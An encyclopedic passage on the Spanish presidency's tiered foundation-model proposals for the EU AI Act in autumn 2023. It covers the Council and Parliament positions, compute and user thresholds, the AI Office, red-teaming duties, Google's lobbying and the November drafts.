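# The Spanish Council presidency's tiered foundation model proposals of autumn 2023

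## What the negotiators disagreed about before October 2023

The Spanish presidency's tiered proposals were draft provisions for the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act. Spain circulated them in October and November 2023, while it chaired the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments make law. They covered foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. One example is GPT-4, the model behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. Each draft put light duties on every foundation model and heavier ones on a narrower group at the top. The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 includes a much altered version of this scheme. The scheme began as an attempt at compromise. By the summer of 2023 the Council and the European Parliament had each taken a position on foundation models, and neither position had tiers.

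### A law about uses

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by intended use. It would ban a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and class a longer list as "high-risk", including screening job applicants and scoring creditworthiness. The provider of a high-risk system (the company that develops it and puts it on the market under its own name) would have to manage its risks, check its data, document the system and show that it met the rules. Most other systems would face few duties or none.

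All of this depended on a system's "intended purpose", meaning the use the provider has in mind and describes in its instructions and marketing. Under the Commission's Article 9, for instance, a provider had to estimate the risks of a system "used in accordance with its intended purpose" and under foreseeable misuse. This is manageable for a tool that ranks job applications but much harder for a model that writes contracts, poems and computer code on request, because its provider has no particular use in mind. A provider that named no high-risk use could plausibly avoid the heavy rules. The duties would then fall to whichever company later built a high-risk product on the model, and that company could seldom inspect the training data or change how the model worked. A Parliament working text of April 2023, *Compromise proposal on General purpose AI systems/value chain* (2023), made this complaint,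 citing the downstream operator's "lack of control" over development and the resulting "power imbalance".

The Commission's proposal had no provisions on foundation models (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023, *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*). Slovenia, which held the Council presidency in late 2021, added an article that mostly confirmed this gap, because a general-purpose system would fall under the Act only once somebody sold or used it for a purpose the Act already covered. France reversed this approach in the first half of 2022, and the Czech presidency completed the change.

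### The Council's position: Article 4b

The Council adopted its "general approach", its common position for the talks with Parliament, on 6 December 2022 (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2022). The member states' ambassadors had approved the wording on 18 November, 12 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its drafters did not have ChatGPT in mind.

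The Council's new Article 4b dealt with general-purpose AI (GPAI) systems. The Council defined these as systems that their providers intend to "perform generally applicable functions", such as speech recognition, translation and question answering. The definition was broad enough to cover an ordinary speech recogniser and did not depend on a system's scale.

Article 4b applied only to GPAI systems that "may be used" as high-risk systems or as components of them. Those systems would have to meet the requirements for high-risk AI after the Commission had adapted the requirements to GPAI, which it had to do within 18 months of the Act's entry into force. Because GPAI systems have no specific intended purpose, providers were to read references to "intended purpose" in the high-risk rules as references to a system's possible high-risk uses. For a capable chatbot, those uses could cover a large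 part of the high-risk list. Providers would also have to keep technical documentation for ten years and give companies building high-risk products the information they needed to comply.

Article 4c exempted a provider from these duties if it excluded all high-risk uses in its instructions, did so in good faith, and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. Article 55a exempted small and medium-sized companies that had no partner or linked enterprises. A start-up in which a large company held a big stake could therefore lose the exemption.

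Kohn and van Neerven describe the Czech presidency as wanting GPAI systems with high-risk uses to meet all the obligations of high-risk systems. The adopted text was softer, since the requirements would not apply until the Commission had reworked them. Article 4b required the Commission to do this through *implementing acts*, where a committee of member-state representatives votes on the Commission's draft, so that the member states would, in the Council of the EU's words, "keep the final say". The alternative was *delegated acts*, which the Commission adopts itself unless Parliament or the Council objects.

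### Parliament's position: Article 28b

The European Parliament approved its version of the AI Act on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions. ChatGPT was then six months old, and most of the debate about AI concerned models like the one it runs on. The Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) contains a new Article 28b, which placed duties directly on the providers of foundation models, regardless of how the models were later used. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* gives the definition of a foundation model as an AI model "trained on broad data at scale", designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks.

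Before putting such a model on the market, its provider would have to:

- identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks to people's health, safety and basic rights, as well as to the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks that remained;
- use only datasets under proper governance, with checks on their sources and on bias;
- achieve "appropriate levels" of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity throughout the model's life;
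- reduce energy use, and build in the means to measure it;
- write technical documentation and instructions for the companies that would build on the model;
- set up a quality management system, and register the model in an EU database.

Providers of generative AI models, which produce text, images, audio or video, also had to meet the Act's transparency rules, build in safeguards against unlawful content and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

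Parliament had already trimmed this list. The April draft required providers to involve independent experts in risk work and model evaluation, while the adopted text gives this as an example of an appropriate method. The adopted Article 28b also omits the April draft's "know your business customer" checks, under which a provider would have collected a copy of an identification document from each company building on its model.

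Parliament's article on foundation models was still demanding. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023), in *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?*, counted 22 requirements on providers in Parliament's text. They scored ten providers on the 12 requirements that outsiders could judge from public information, with up to four points for each. Only the open-source effort of Hugging Face and BigScience reached 75% of the available points, while AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Anthropic fell below 25%. The researchers nonetheless judged compliance feasible, partly because a provider that matched the higher of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's scores on each requirement would earn 42 of the 48 points. This is decent evidence that providers could meet the disclosure requirements, which made up much of what was scored, but weaker evidence about the article as a whole because, as the researchers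 acknowledge, they left out some of the most substantive requirements.

Article 28b had no tiers and no exemption for small companies, and it covered models released under open-source licences. A three-person team giving away a modest model therefore had the same duties as OpenAI.

### Where the two positions parted

In a Council of the EU note of 28 November 2023, the Spanish presidency compared the two articles and concluded that they addressed "different parts of the AI value chain" in response to the same concerns. That description understates the difference, because in practice the two texts would have treated many of the same companies in opposite ways.

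A large developer that offered a powerful model but forbade all high-risk uses in its terms might have had no obligations under Article 4b of the Council's text, if the exclusion was in good faith. Under Parliament's text, all of Article 28b applied to it. An independent start-up with its own model was exempt from the Council's requirements but fully bound by Parliament's. An ordinary speech recogniser, by contrast, was a GPAI system under the Council's definition but probably too narrow to be a foundation model under Parliament's.

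The two institutions also disagreed about who should settle the details. Parliament wrote its requirements into the law itself, while the Council left its own for the Commission and a committee of member states to work out after the law was in force.

### Two ways to measure size

The later drafts drew on two existing measures to identify the most powerful or most widely used models.

One was training compute, the total amount of arithmetic a developer's computers perform while training a model. It is measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations. Each is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers commonly use for fractions and for very large or small values. A common rule of thumb puts a language model's training compute at about six times the number of its parameters (the internal values that training adjusts) times the number of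 tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data. The factor is six because processing each token takes roughly two operations per parameter, and working out how the parameters should change takes about four more.

Suppose a company trains a model with 50 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens. The estimate is then:

6 × (50 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 6 × 10²³ FLOP

This figure is the total number of operations used in training, not the number per second. A single chip performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would take about 47 years to complete the training, and a thousand such chips would take about 17 days, but the training compute would be the same. The measure appeals to regulators because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no finished model to test. But compute is only an indirect measure of what a model can do, since better data or methods can produce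 a more capable model from the same amount.

Parliament's drafters had already considered a compute threshold. The April draft defined "large training runs" as those needing computing resources above "a very high threshold", which a new European AI Office would set. The office would also have recorded and monitored such runs and reported on foundation models every year. Developers of models trained in such runs would have had no extra duties.

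The other measure was the number of users, which had a precedent in the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms. That law has general rules for platforms and stricter ones for "very large" platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million average monthly active users in the EU, or about a tenth of the population. Once the Commission designates them, they must assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their services and pay for independent audits.

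The European Parliament's AI text also used the figure of 45 million. Recital 80a called for joint investigations by national authorities where an AI system or foundation model posed a risk likely to affect at least 45 million people in more than one member state. This threshold counted people at risk rather than users, and meeting it triggered an investigation rather than ongoing duties. The later Spanish drafts followed the platform rule more closely.

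### The procedure and the calendar

Parliament and the Council both had to approve the same text before the AI Act could become law. They negotiated it in *trilogues*, closed meetings with the Commission. Parliament's lead negotiators were Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal. The Council's presidency negotiated on its behalf. The presidency rotates among member states every six months, and Spain held it from July to December 2023.

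A presidency negotiates for all the member states and needs their backing for any concession. According to the Council of the EU's note of 25 September 2023, Spain took its compromise texts to the Telecom Working Party, where officials from the member states go through drafts in detail, between 12 and 20 September. It then revised the texts and put them to Coreper, the committee of the member states' ambassadors, which was due to meet on 29 September to give Spain a revised mandate for the trilogue of 2 and 3 October. Spain therefore had to negotiate every compromise with both the other governments and Parliament, and either side could refuse it.

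At the first political trilogue on 14 June, straight after Parliament's vote, the three institutions did little more than set out their priorities. At the second, on 18 July, they agreed some of the less controversial parts and most of the chapter on support for innovation. The third, in Strasbourg on 2 and 3 October, was meant to settle the Act's scope and which systems counted as high-risk. According to the Council of the EU's note of 17 October 2023, the talks on those questions "proved inconclusive".

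Foundation models had not yet come up for decision. In their September working tables, the negotiators marked in red the passages that depended on larger political questions, including foundation models. Two more trilogues were scheduled, for 24 October and 6 December. Spain would hand the presidency to Belgium in January 2024, and voters would elect a new Parliament in June. Because a deal would still need legal checks and formal votes, Kohn and van Neerven put the real deadline for an agreement at around February.

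## The October note on "very capable" foundation models

The idea of sorting foundation models into tiers came up at the Strasbourg trilogue of 2 and 3 October 2023 and seems to have come from the Commission rather than Spain. The French news service Contexte reported that the Commission had "verbally proposed" a two-tier compromise there. All foundation models would follow a set of good practices, such as documentation, testing and checks on sources. Models and GPAI systems with "significant impact" might also need evaluations or outside audits. The Commission had not settled where to draw the line, although one of Contexte's sources thought that "size could be a criterion". The evidence is third-hand, because Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023) relies on a consultancy's newsletter for Contexte's report. But it dates from the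 days of the trilogue, and one of Contexte's sources worked at the Commission.

The member states were due to hear the plan on 6 October. *Biggest AI Systems Poised for Stricter Set of EU Rules* (Bloomberg News, 2023) reports that negotiators from all three institutions had backed it by then, though they had no written draft. The negotiators wanted to address concerns about powerful models such as GPT-4 without overburdening start-ups. Bloomberg compared the approach to the Digital Services Act.

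Other accounts credit different institutions with tiered regulation. *Byte by byte* (2023), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, describes it as Parliament's suggestion. Parliament's text did place extra duties on generative models, but it defined them by what they produce, not by how powerful they are, so it only slightly resembles the tiered approach. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis written after the December deal, traces the final rules to the Commission and the Spanish presidency together. This is probably fair, since the available evidence suggests that the Commission supplied the idea and Spain, which had to find terms acceptable to both the governments and Parliament, wrote it up as its own proposal.

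### A paper for discussion

The presidency sent a note, Council of the EU document 13921/23, to the member states' ambassadors in Coreper on 17 October, after consulting their governments from 4 to 12 October, both in the Telecom Working Party and informally. The part on foundation models is section I of Annex II, although the page headers wrongly read "Annex I".

In the section on foundation models, the presidency offered potential "landing zones", negotiators' jargon for outcomes that both sides might accept, "without concrete drafting proposals". It asked only for "early feedback and views". For the testing of high-risk systems in real-world conditions, by contrast, the presidency set out full draft articles beside the earlier versions in the same note and asked whether the ambassadors could accept the changes.

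Spain planned to discuss the landing zones with Parliament on 24 October, have officials turn any common understanding into legal text, and then return to Coreper for a revised mandate before the trilogue of 6 December. After Coreper met on 20 October, Spain knew how the governments had reacted to the tiers, but it entered the October trilogue without a formal mandate to agree to them. The section is therefore worded tentatively, with frequent use of "could", and its two user thresholds are in square brackets, which usually mark numbers in EU drafts that are still open.

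### Models, stronger models and popular products

The note had three categories instead of the Commission's two tiers because the presidency wanted to regulate some products as well as the models inside them. The presidency praised the Council's earlier work on GPAI systems and wanted to keep it. It also accepted Parliament's view that models needed their own rules, since a company building on a model cannot make its product safe and lawful without information from the model's provider. For the strongest models, the presidency was also concerned about "systemic risk", such as a threat to life or public health at large, or damage to democratic processes through mass disinformation.

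Much of the scheme relied on *red-teaming*, in which testers try to make a model fail or behave harmfully so that its provider can fix the weaknesses.

| Category | What it covers | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| All foundation models | Models able to "competently perform a wide range of distinctive tasks" | Document the model and its training, including the results of internal red-teaming; evaluate the model with standard benchmarks and record the results; give information to companies building on the model and let them test it |
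| Very capable foundation models | Models with capabilities beyond the state of the art | All the duties above, plus regular red-teaming by outside testers; a system for assessing and reducing risks, including systemic ones; regular compliance checks by independent auditors or researchers |
| GPAI systems used at scale | Products with very large numbers of business users or end users | Regular red-teaming by outside testers; a system for assessing and reducing risks, including systemic ones |

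The baseline tier's duties, which the presidency called "basic transparency obligations", were much lighter than those in Parliament's Article 28b. Parliament would have made every provider identify and reduce foreseeable risks, whereas the note required this only for the upper tier and for popular products. The note omitted Parliament's requirements on energy use, data governance and quality management. Authorities could ask to see a provider's documentation only "upon alert", meaning after somebody had raised a concern.

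Copyright was the exception to this light treatment. EU law already let rights holders opt out of having their works mined for training data. Under the note, every foundation model provider would have to show that it had taken adequate measures to respect those opt-outs, and publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it had trained on. An EU office would supply a template for the summary to standardize the level of detail.

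Providers of very capable models would have to carry out the red-teaming and have the risk system in place before release, and again if they retrained the model. The presidency did not explain how much further training would count as retraining, which matters to companies that update their models every few weeks. Providers would have to send the red-teaming results to the new office. The note describes the auditors' task after release as checking compliance with the transparency obligations, so a provider with complete paperwork and poor safeguards might have passed.

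The presidency was also unsure what good risk management for such models would look like, since knowledge of systemic risks was "still evolving". It proposed a forum where providers of very capable models would compare practices and write a voluntary code of conduct. The Commission would endorse the code, and the office would monitor whether providers followed it. Providers would have to assess and reduce risks, but they would draft much of the guidance on how to do so.

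Two further rules would apply across the three categories. Providers of systems that generate content would have to make their output detectable as artificial, as far as technically feasible. Every provider of a GPAI system, however small, would also have to state whether customers could use it for high-risk purposes. If the provider allowed such uses, the system would have to meet the high-risk requirements for each of them. If it excluded them, it would have to take measures to detect and prevent them. This last duty was stricter than the Council's Article 4c, under which a good-faith exclusion in the instructions was generally enough.

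### How a model would become "very capable"

The presidency proposed to define very capable models as those with abilities that exceed the current state of the art and "may not yet be fully understood". Regulators could not have applied this definition directly because, as the presidency acknowledged, there were not yet tools to predict or measure such capabilities. The presidency therefore used the model's training compute, in FLOPs, as a proxy.

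The note gives no figure for the compute threshold. It describes the threshold as the amount of compute experts expected the best models of 2024 and 2025 to need, so that the rule would cover the most advanced models when the Act entered into force. It also does not name the body that would set the initial figure. Later changes would depend on measuring methods that the Commission would set out in implementing acts, which would have given the member states' representatives a vote on those methods. Experts and interested parties would also have a say before any change to the threshold.

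According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, the thresholds debated in the trilogue ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁶ FLOP, a 100,000-fold difference. A thousand chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would reach the lowest figure in about 42 minutes and the highest in nearly eight years. Training a model with 50 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens would take roughly 6 × 10²³ FLOP, far above the lowest figure and far below the highest. A threshold of 10²¹ FLOP could have put many small developers' models in the upper tier, and one of 10²⁶ perhaps no model then on the market.

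Because the reference point was 2024 and 2025, a threshold set for the next generation of models might well have left out GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. But Dragoș Tudorache, one of Parliament's negotiators, said just before the trilogue that any definition would include models such as ChatGPT, "because it is at the top of the food chain", as Fleming-Jones reported in *EU AI Act trilogue to wrangle foundation models, governance issues* (2023). Tudorache added that the negotiators were still looking for technical criteria. The two sides could agree on a "very capable" tier in October partly because nobody had yet specified which models it covered.

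Crossing the threshold would not have settled a model's status. It would have created a rebuttable presumption, which worked like this:

1. The provider finds that its model has reached the FLOP threshold. The law now presumes that the model is very capable, and the provider must notify the office.
2. In the same notification, the provider may argue that the model should not count as very capable despite its compute.
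3. If the provider does not argue this, or does not succeed, the upper-tier duties apply.
4. Separately, the office may "exceptionally" treat a model below the threshold as very capable, notably after an investigation prompted by a warning from scientists.

If a company used a vast amount of compute on an outdated training method and its model was no better than its rivals' older ones, it would have a good case for rebuttal. Another company might train a small model on the outputs of a large one and obtain unusual abilities with very little compute. That model would fall below the threshold, and the office would have to rely on outside researchers to notice it.

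The note does not specify how strong the provider's evidence had to be, how long the office had to respond, or whether the provider had to do external red-teaming in the meantime. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* likens the later version of this procedure to the one in the Digital Markets Act, the EU's 2022 law on dominant online platforms. That law lets a company that meets its numerical tests argue that it should still be exempt from the special duties. Under the Digital Services Act, by contrast, a platform that disputes its designation has to go to court.

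The presidency offered two other measures that could supplement compute. The first was the amount of training data, which it thought would remain a stable indicator in the coming years. This would have added only limited information, since training data is already one of the two main factors in a language model's compute. The second was the number of high-risk applications that companies had built on the model. To make that count possible, anyone registering a high-risk system would have to name its foundation model.

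Counting applications measures a model's influence on people's lives, which compute does not. A small model used to screen job applicants at hundreds of companies arguably deserves attention. But the count is zero on the day of release, so it could not have triggered the duties a provider had to meet before putting a model on the market, except for a later version of the same model.

### Counting users

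For GPAI systems, the presidency proposed a threshold of [10 000] registered business users, by which it meant developers, or [45 million] registered end users. The Digital Markets Act uses both numbers, and the Digital Services Act uses the second. Later texts used the business-user figure as a test for models rather than systems.

Those two laws count *active* users, but the note counts *registered* ones. A popular chatbot that people could use without an account might have had few registered users, while abandoned accounts would still have counted. The presidency saw a different difficulty. A company can easily see who its customers are when it offers its system through an API, an interface that passes their requests to the provider's own servers, but not when it offers the system as a software library that developers download and run themselves. The Commission would have to work out a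 counting method in an implementing act.

Here too, a provider could ask for an exemption by showing that its system did not pose the specific risks that come with wide adoption. The presidency also floated extending the duties to less popular systems if they created risks that nobody could adequately address at the level of the underlying model.

A company with both a very capable model and a popular chatbot would have fallen into two categories, with external red-teaming and a risk system required for each. A start-up that had never trained a model could have taken on heavy duties by building a successful product on another company's model. The presidency admitted that the "interplay between risk mitigation at system level and at model level" needed more thought, and said it wanted to spare smaller companies a disproportionate burden. It suggested only that codes of conduct could cover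 both levels. It left open whether safeguards against illegal or harmful output belonged in the model or in the product.

### The AI Office

Under the Commission's original proposal, national authorities would enforce the Act. The presidency kept this arrangement for ordinary AI systems, but thought that "centralising expertise would be important" for foundation models and GPAI systems because they were so complex and capable. A new AI Office would therefore provide EU-wide supervision of foundation models and of GPAI systems used at scale.

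The Office could demand documentation, organise compliance checks and investigate after an alert. It could order corrective action, "including suspension of the model as a last resort". Suspending a model might also have stopped every product built on it from working. The list of powers does not mention fines. The Office would also issue warnings about serious risks, take complaints from citizens, develop standard evaluation methods, and run a forum with open-source developers.

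The outside testers would come from a register of *vetted red-testers*, which providers could consult. The Office would check the competence of the individual experts and organisations on it. The presidency borrowed the idea from the Digital Services Act, which gives expert organisations the status of "trusted flaggers". Platforms must give priority to their reports of illegal content. The presidency did not settle whether a provider could choose its own tester from the register or who would pay, and both affect how independent the testing would be.

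The Office was to look like a "self-standing organisation", with its own online presence, but sit administratively inside the Commission. The presidency argued that this would save money because the Commission already had relevant staff in its European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which supports enforcement of the Digital Services Act, and could draw on the EU's supercomputing programme. Levies on very capable models and on GPAI systems used at scale could pay for the additional staff. Parliament's representatives opposed financing the Office through a management fee, according to Morgan Lewis' *European Trilogue Session on EU AI Act Concludes with Questions Remaining* (2023).

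### Google's objections

Companies lobbied the governments during these discussions. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained several of their papers through freedom of information requests to the Swedish government. One was Google's "non-paper", an informal position document, titled *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023).

Corporate Europe Observatory says Google intervened a couple of days after a Microsoft paper of 13 October. It treats the Microsoft paper as proof of inside knowledge, arguing that the tiers became public only on 17 October. That inference is weak because Bloomberg had reported the plan on 6 October. Google's paper is stronger evidence, if the dating is right, because it uses the terms "very capable foundation models" and "general purpose AI systems at scale" and objects to counting high-risk applications, a detail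 absent from Bloomberg's report.

Google asked the negotiators to reject the at-scale category. (Corporate Europe Observatory reports that Google wanted the tier for advanced models rejected, but in the non-paper Google makes this request about popular systems.) It argued that the category overlapped with the rules for very capable models and that nobody had identified a risk specific to GPAI systems. It also considered user numbers a poor measure of risk, because a system with few users can do great harm if they make decisions in critical sectors, while millions of people may use another for trivial tasks.

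Google argued against the compute threshold by imagining two models trained with the same number of FLOPs. One developer checks its data carefully and keeps testing the model, and the other does not, so the first model is safer. Google also pointed out that better methods let small models such as Mistral 7B perform surprisingly well. This second argument raises a real difficulty for any fixed threshold, which the presidency had tried to address by updating the threshold and designating some models below it. The example of the two models is less persuasive, because the threshold was meant to decide whose models needed outside testing, and such testing is one way to find out which developer had been careful.

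If the Act had to have an extra tier, Google wanted it defined by evaluations of a model's capabilities. Google compared these evaluations to crash tests, which examine how a car performs rather than how it was built. It conceded that they were "still very nascent" and that capability is not the same thing as risk. It therefore wanted the law to state only the objective, and voluntary codes or similar forums to settle which models were in scope and what their providers had to do.

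Like Google, the presidency hoped to measure capabilities directly one day. Until then, the presidency would have used compute, whereas Google would have had no fixed test. Under Google's plan, no model would have been in the upper tier until experts and companies agreed on the evaluations, and the companies would have helped decide whether the rules covered them.

The crash-test comparison also fits awkwardly with Google's resistance to compulsory outside testing. A car maker has to pass crash tests before it can sell a new model in the EU, and it cannot assess its own results. Google's practical objections were more substantial. It argued that red-teaming had no settled standards, qualified testers were scarce, and the same people might see several competitors' secrets. It proposed that providers disclose their red-teaming methods but not the results. It welcomed the expertise that an AI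 Office could bring, but warned that splitting enforcement between the Office and at least 27 national authorities would produce inconsistent decisions.

Google had a direct interest in the tiered rules. Corporate Europe Observatory cites an estimate by The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, that about ten providers would fall into the upper tier, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. But distrust of the compute threshold extended beyond the largest companies, and the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023) also rejected it.

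### The trilogue of 24 October

The negotiators met in Brussels on the evening of 24 October. They settled how to classify high-risk systems and appeared close to agreement on foundation models. The law firm Morgan Lewis relayed reports of agreement on a tiered approach, with stricter obligations for "high-impact" models and central supervision by an AI Office in the Commission. Agence Europe's *Despite progress on foundation models, negotiations between EU Council and European Parliament* also described progress, but IAPP's *Proposed AI Act negotiations enter final stages* (2023) mentioned only "general guidance" on the stronger models.

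The official record is even more reserved. A Council of the EU note of 24 November described the meeting as a further exploration of possible compromises on foundation models and governance, and recorded that "no agreements were made on any of these topics". The accounts are compatible if the negotiators liked the principle of tiers but committed to nothing. Tudorache had told Fleming-Jones that a final deal was possible by mid-November if they made enough progress that week. Officials had planned nine technical meetings before the trilogue of 6 December, and they still had no criterion for placing models in the upper tier.

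## The early November draft on "high-impact" foundation models

Less than two weeks after the October trilogue, Spain put the tiers into legal language. Kohn and van Neerven date the draft to 5 November 2023, and the news site Euractiv revealed it two days later. The draft renamed the upper tier from "very capable" to "high-impact" foundation models, a term that had already appeared in reports of the trilogue.

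The October note is an official Council document, but the November draft became known through the press. Its details come from Euractiv's reporting and from summaries by lawyers, some of whom cite Euractiv. These accounts are reasonably reliable on the main duties but less so on the exact wording. Kohn and van Neerven attribute the draft to the Council "under the Spanish presidency", but the member states had not approved it.

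### Defining the two tiers

Kohn and van Neerven quote a definition of "foundation model" that the Council had "recently introduced", very probably in this draft. It covers a "large AI model" trained on "a large amount of data" and able to "competently perform a wide range of distinctive tasks". Examples of these tasks include generating text, images, video and computer code, and conversing in "lateral language", presumably a slip for "natural language".

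The phrase about distinctive tasks comes from the October note. Parliament's definition depended partly on what a model was designed for, while this one depends on what the model can do, which an outsider can test more easily. An ordinary speech recogniser would probably fall outside this definition. But the definition uses "large" twice without giving a number, and "competently" has no meaning until somebody chooses a pass mark. These gaps mattered less in the baseline tier, where a company that wrongly thought it was covered would mostly have done unnecessary paperwork.

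The boundary of the upper tier mattered more, and the draft did not define it. Kohn and van Neerven describe the tier as meant for the most powerful models, those with "a greater impact on society". The Commission would have had to set the criteria in secondary legislation within 18 months of the Act's entry into force. In October, the presidency had chosen training compute as the measure and had wanted the rule to cover the most advanced models from the day the Act took effect. Under the November draft, a provider might have had to wait a year and a half to learn whether its model was in the upper tier.

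"Most powerful" is a comparison, so a model's status would depend on its rivals. If the Commission had reserved the tier for models close to the best available, a model that led the field in spring could have dropped out by autumn because other companies had released better ones, even though its users and faults had not changed. A fixed threshold would instead cover more and more models as computing gets cheaper, including some that are no longer remarkable.

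"Impact on society" is easier to measure in absolute terms, for example by counting users, but a model's impact may not match its power. A company might release a very powerful model to a few dozen research groups, while millions of people rely on a mediocre one built into their office software. The presidency's new name for the tier, "high-impact", fits the second model better, although the presidency's concern about systemic risk in October was mainly about models like the first.

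### Duties for all models and for the upper tier

Every provider of a foundation model would have had to supply technical documentation of the model's capabilities and limits, along with proof that it complied with copyright law. Both duties carried over from October's baseline tier.

Providers of high-impact models would also have had to register them in the EU's public database, assess their systemic risks and submit to audits. Parliament had wanted every foundation model in the database, and the October note did not include registration among the upper-tier duties. Spain therefore seems to have taken the registration duty from Parliament's text and applied it only to high-impact models. The concession was small, since registration takes a large developer little effort, but it would have let the public see which models the stricter rules covered.

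*BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Bareis, 2023) describes the regime for these models as red-teaming before release and auditing afterwards. In this account, red-teamers try to bypass a model's safeguards or manipulate how it works, and outside auditors then examine the model and its dataset for bias and security problems. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (Stanford CRFM, 2023) also credits the Spanish position with the idea of external audits and included them in its own compromise proposal.

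The draft also had rules for GPAI systems, the products built on these models. A provider that licensed such a system to a company using it for high-risk purposes would have had to specify the possible high-risk uses and give that company the information it needed to comply. This looks lighter than the October plan, which would have required a provider that allowed high-risk uses to make the system itself meet the high-risk requirements. Kohn and van Neerven mention no counterpart to October's separate category for GPAI systems used at scale.

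### The governance draft

Spain set out the enforcement of these duties in a companion text. Akin's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) dates this text to 7 November, two days after the draft on duties (5 November). This is the best date available, but Akin, a law firm, published its note the same day, so it may be when the news came out rather than when Spain sent the text to the other negotiators.

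The fullest account, *EU's AI Governance Framework Takes Shape*, is an unsigned, undated article that appears to rewrite someone else's report. Its outline is credible because Digital Watch's *EU Council's Spanish presidency proposes governance framework for AI foundation models* and Akin both describe the same Commission powers, red teams and sanctions. The finer details, such as who could complain and how auditors would get access to a model, come only from the unsigned article.

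The draft would have given the Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce the duties on foundation models. In October, the presidency had already proposed EU-wide supervision by an AI Office inside the Commission, but the word "exclusive" made it clearer that national authorities would not enforce the same duties in parallel. The Commission would have set its enforcement procedures, the audit arrangements and the AI Office's role through implementing acts, so the member states would have kept a vote on how it used its powers.

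Suppose a software company builds a tool for hospitals on another company's foundation model and discovers that certain phrasings make the model give dangerous advice. Under the governance draft, the case could have gone like this:

1. The software company complains to the Commission, which it may do because it has a contract with the model's provider. The Commission could also start an investigation itself or act on a complaint from a new scientific panel.
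2. The Commission asks the provider for its documentation on the model's capabilities and limitations. If this raises concerns, it can ask for more information.
3. The Commission audits the model, or delegates the work to independent auditors or approved red-teamers.
4. If the audit reveals serious risks, the Commission opens a dialogue with the provider and can request corrective measures.
5. If the provider does not cooperate, the Commission can fine it a percentage of its worldwide turnover.

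Spain left the percentage of turnover blank, but the October list of powers had not mentioned fines at all. A fine tied to turnover can hurt a very large company when a fixed sum may not. The October note would have let authorities see a provider's documentation only after someone raised an alert, whereas the November draft would let the Commission begin on its own initiative.

The November draft may have left private citizens unable to complain directly. In October, the AI Office was to take their complaints, but the November list of complainants included only companies with a contract and the scientific panel. A patient harmed by the hospital tool would have had to persuade one of them, or the Commission itself, to act.

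In October, the auditors' task was to check compliance with the transparency obligations. The governance draft would have broadened audits to include investigations of safety risks after the scientific panel issued a "qualified report", in effect a formal warning.

Auditors and red-teamers could request access to the model through an API, which is enough to test whether it gives dangerous advice but not to examine its training data or internal parameters. The dataset review that Bareis describes would therefore have needed more than API access. Stanford CRFM proposed that the AI Office decide how much access auditors needed in each case, after consulting the auditors and the provider.

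### Who would do the red-teaming

In October, the presidency had wanted outside testers to examine every upper-tier model regularly. The governance draft called for internal or external red teams to carry out adversarial evaluations of high-impact models. According to Akin, the Commission would have had to use such evaluations. The unsigned article adds that the red team could come from the provider itself.

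This was a significant retreat. A company's own staff know its model best and can start testing long before release. But their colleagues are waiting to launch it, and their employer decides what to do with unfavourable findings. The change moved the draft closer to the position of Google, which had resisted compulsory outside testing. That does not prove Google caused the change, since the shortage of qualified testers was also a practical problem for the presidency.

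The Commission would have kept a register of vetted red-teamers for external evaluations and set the selection procedure in delegated acts, which Parliament could block. Candidates would have needed expertise and independence from foundation model providers. However, these requirements would have had little effect if a provider could always choose its own team instead.

The scientific panel would have helped develop methods for evaluating models, advised on which were high-impact and monitored them for safety risks. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* lists almost identical tasks for the panel in the December deal, which is further reason to trust the unsigned article on this point.

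Panel members had to act objectively and disclose conflicts of interest, but they could also apply to become vetted red-teamers. The same scientist might therefore have signed the warning that triggered an audit and then been paid to carry it out. Some overlap is hard to avoid in a field with few qualified people, but a rule barring members from audits they had prompted would have prevented the worst conflicts.

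### Parliament's reply

Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei were Parliament's lead negotiators, or *co-rapporteurs*. According to Euractiv, their offices sent other members of Parliament a reaction to the draft on Wednesday 8 November, for discussion at a political meeting the next day.

Parliament's negotiators kept the central idea of a special regime for high-impact models. This was a large concession, because Parliament had voted in June for one demanding set of duties for every foundation model. They disagreed with Spain mainly over who should define the upper tier. The presidency wanted to leave the criteria to the Commission. Kohn and van Neerven explain that Parliament wanted them in the Act so that it could legislate on such an important decision.

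Parliament had a good case. The EU's treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for the legislators, and which companies bear the heaviest duties is arguably one of them. Under the presidency's plan, Parliament would have voted for a tier without knowing which models were in it. The presidency's best counterargument was that a numerical threshold fixed in late 2023 could have been out of date before it applied.

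DLA Piper (2023), another law firm, lists the co-rapporteurs' proposed criteria as:

- the size of the data sample;
- the number of parameters in the model;
- the computing resources;
- performance on benchmarks, which are standard tests that allow comparison between models.

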